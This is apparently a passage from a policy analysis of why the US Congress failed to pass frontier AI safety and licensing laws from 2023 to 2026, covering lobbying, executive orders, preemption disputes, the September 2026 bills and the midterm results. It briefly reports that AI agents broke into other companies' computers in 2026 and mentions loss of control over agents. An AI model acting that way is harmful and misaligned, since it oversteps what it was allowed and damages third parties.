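Critics also questioned the funding behind the push for licensing. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was funding the salaries of AI fellows whom a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from existing harms to speculative disasters. They also feared that a licensing regime like Blumenthal and Hawley's would protect the leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the foundation.

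Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for a belief in long-term risks. In December 2023, Politico reported that large technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, were helping to fund a separate group of AI fellows in Congress. Both sides of the debate therefore had outside money.

The criticism had some merit because Congress has few technical experts of its own, so whoever pays for the fellows can affect which problems seem urgent, even without giving instructions. But it is a weak explanation for the frameworks' failure, because licensing should have done better if the fellows had as much influence as their critics feared. The dispute may have made some senators more suspicious of licensing, though that is speculation.

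### Biden's order and the 2024 election

Biden's executive order already required developers to report on their largest models, so a senator could reasonably have felt that a law was less urgent. The administration still asked Congress to legislate after issuing the order, according to the Associated Press.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI probably had only a small effect on Congress's failure to act. If it had been the main obstacle, senators should have hurried to replace it after Trump rescinded it in January 2025. But Hawley and Blumenthal took eight more months to introduce S. 2938, which has not passed.

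The 2024 election mattered more, at least to the Romney group. In July, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation. Republicans who supported a license based on the order's compute threshold would have contradicted their own candidate. In November, Trump won the presidency and Republicans won both chambers of Congress, so by the time Romney introduced his bill, his party had good reason to wait a few weeks and write its own policy. He seems to have expected this, since he offered the bill as a starting point for the incoming administration.

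The election explains much less about Blumenthal and Hawley, who missed their own deadline ten months before anyone voted.

### A second chance in 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, several of the old obstacles were gone. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill with 15 months left in the 119th Congress. Biden's order was no longer in force. Thune, who had asked for a floor vote on his own AI bill in 2024, was now majority leader and could schedule floor votes. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI wanted more government oversight, and AI agents had broken into other companies' computers.

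Warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI added to the pressure that month. On September 15, Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They did not get one before Congress left for the midterm elections.

A framework needed a bill to become law, but having one was not enough. Opposition from the leading developers can't have been decisive, because Congress also failed to act when those developers asked for rules.

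Not all of the industry had come to support regulation, however. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who wanted light rules for AI. Executives can fund such candidates even while their company publicly asks for federal regulation.

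### The fight over state laws

By 2026, whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption, had become a central dispute. Many Republicans and AI companies wanted any federal law to do this. The two frameworks had barely addressed the issue, and neither had proposed preemption.

Supporters of preemption first sought it while offering little federal regulation in return. Cruz championed a moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) describes how such attempts failed against bipartisan opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit some federal funding to those states.

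Supporters of federal safety rules and supporters of preempting state laws could each block the other's proposal. The obvious compromise was to combine the two, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Republican and the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, tried in a 269-page draft in June 2026. The draft paired safety frameworks, twice-yearly audits and fines of up to $1 million a day with a three-year ban on state laws about developing AI models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labor groups criticized the ban.

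Trump's June 2026 order, which asked developers to share new models with the government for 30 days before release, may have made a deal harder to reach. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* quoted Cantwell as saying that before the order, "we were willing to talk". Asked whether Congress could pass something that year, she answered, "It's June." Semafor also reported that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over any deal, and that Republicans like Hawley did not want to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory.

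### Five proposals in September

On September 10, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut".

| Proposal | Main sponsors or negotiators | What it would do | What happened by the end of September 2026 |
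|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Require developers to take part in government testing before release | The sponsors asked for a vote and did not get one |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a "kill switch" in advanced models sold in the United States | A Republican objected |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Give a federal board access to new models 45 days before release | A Republican objected |
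| Senate bill on catastrophic risk | Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Not settled | Talks stalled |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders against dangerous models | House leaders planned no action before the recess |

John Kennedy of Louisiana, who had doubted in 2023 that Congress was ready to write a good AI bill, now had his own, and on September 16 he asked for unanimous consent to advance it. His fellow Republican Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay.

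The more important objection came on September 29, when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, where S. 5616 also put oversight. The board would get access to new models and set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible".

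Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws as well. He said he shared the concerns about safety but warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

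An objection to unanimous consent shows only one senator's position. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and no committee had examined it, so Cruz, the Commerce chair, was likely to object. Warner probably expected this and wanted to put Cruz on record. He promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Cruz was by then negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Thune and Klobuchar, the lead sponsors of S. 3312, but the talks had stalled by the day he blocked Warner's bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement". The committee would therefore not vote on a bill before the election, and Cruz said this frustrated him.

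Cruz may well have been sincere. His committee had already approved several narrower AI bills in 2026, on chatbots, children's privacy and AI toys, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. He had worked on the chatbot bill with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who also sponsored the bill Cruz blocked. Cruz was willing to regulate some AI products, but he opposed giving an agency broad power over the most capable models, which was the main idea in both older frameworks.

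### The president's opposition

Trump made a vote even less likely. In mid-September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Solender. The Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that on September 29 he promised never to hold back AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

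That day he met the heads of the largest technology companies at the White House, and several of them signed a voluntary statement on safety. When reporters asked why the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The signatories acknowledged in the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law at some point.

House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him. Johnson had largely deferred to the White House on AI, the Associated Press reported, and after the meeting he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, but the House left for about six weeks.

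Resistance from Republican leaders is the best-documented explanation for the lack of a law in 2026. Johnson controlled the House floor, Cruz controlled the committee that had S. 2938, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. But Republicans were not united. Hawley called for compulsory testing in the *Washington Post* on the day of the White House meeting, Kennedy wanted his proposed kill switch, and Obernolte was working with Trahan. Resistance from Trump and Cruz also can't explain why a Democratic Senate under Biden passed no such law.

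In both periods, many people could stop a bill, because opponents needed to block it at only one stage. In 2024, S. 3312 had support from both parties but never got floor time. In 2026, several groups of lawmakers wanted a law, but each had its own bill and conditions.

Another explanation for the delay, according to Warner, is that Congress waits for a disaster. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he told the Associated Press. Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic, when the damage was obvious and enormous. The agent attacks of 2026 alarmed people who followed AI, but most Americans lost nothing. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, and otherwise take up the subject afterward.

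### The election of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In one exit poll, reported in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Many were probably thinking about electricity bills rather than frontier model safety, since voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers.

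The new majority removes two of the obstacles that S. 2938 faced. Johnson will no longer control the House floor, and Cruz will no longer chair Commerce. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would normally replace him. She has published her own plan, which would require developers to report safety incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents.

Senate Democrats have 56 votes and still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, down from nine in 2023 and 2024. That looks achievable because Hawley and Kennedy already favor some regulation. The two parties can also agree on some AI-related questions. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the permit rules for large construction projects and protect households from the energy costs of data centers.

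A veto by Trump would be much harder to overcome. Even if every Democrat voted to override it, the override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A law on frontier AI therefore probably needs Trump's consent, or at least his indifference, until his term ends in January 2029.

Democrats have also started to argue about who should write the law. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was running against Schumer for Senate leader, wanted a joint House-Senate committee. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming House committee leaders agreed with him and lobbied against a select panel to protect their own authority. On December 1, Democrats reelected Schumer,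 who had not taken a position on the idea.

Blumenthal and Hawley faced a split between committees in 2023, when they ran AI hearings in one committee and Commerce ran them in another. A select committee could handle the whole subject, but many such committees can only investigate and recommend, not send a bill to the floor. It might also take months to set up. It would be faster for Schumer to give one existing committee the lead and a deadline.

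The dispute over state laws also continues. Lau and colleagues describe how Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She also wanted disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him. That would please the Democrats who dislike preemption, but a bill with no Republican coauthor would be harder to get past the Senate and Trump.

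Cruz still hoped that the two parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. Van Hollen was less hopeful. He compared the Senate to a glacier facing a torrent of AI risks, according to Omni's *Förnyad vilja att enas om AI-reglering i USA*, a Swedish summary of a *New York Times* report.

### What could still pass in 2026

In December 2026, the export provision was the part of the 2023 framework closest to becoming law. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted to limit the transfer of advanced AI hardware to China, and lawmakers from both parties were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported including some restrictions. A scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a customer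 accused of helping China get restricted chips had strengthened the case for them.

Chip controls had several advantages over licensing. Lawmakers could attach them to a defense bill that Congress passes almost every year, so they didn't need separate floor time. Members of both parties already wanted to restrict China's access to advanced technology. The controls also mainly restricted what companies could sell abroad, so Congress didn't have to agree on how to regulate AI at home.

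S. 2938 had no such vehicle. It will expire with the 119th Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it in the last weeks of the session. Hawley and Blumenthal will probably have to reintroduce it.
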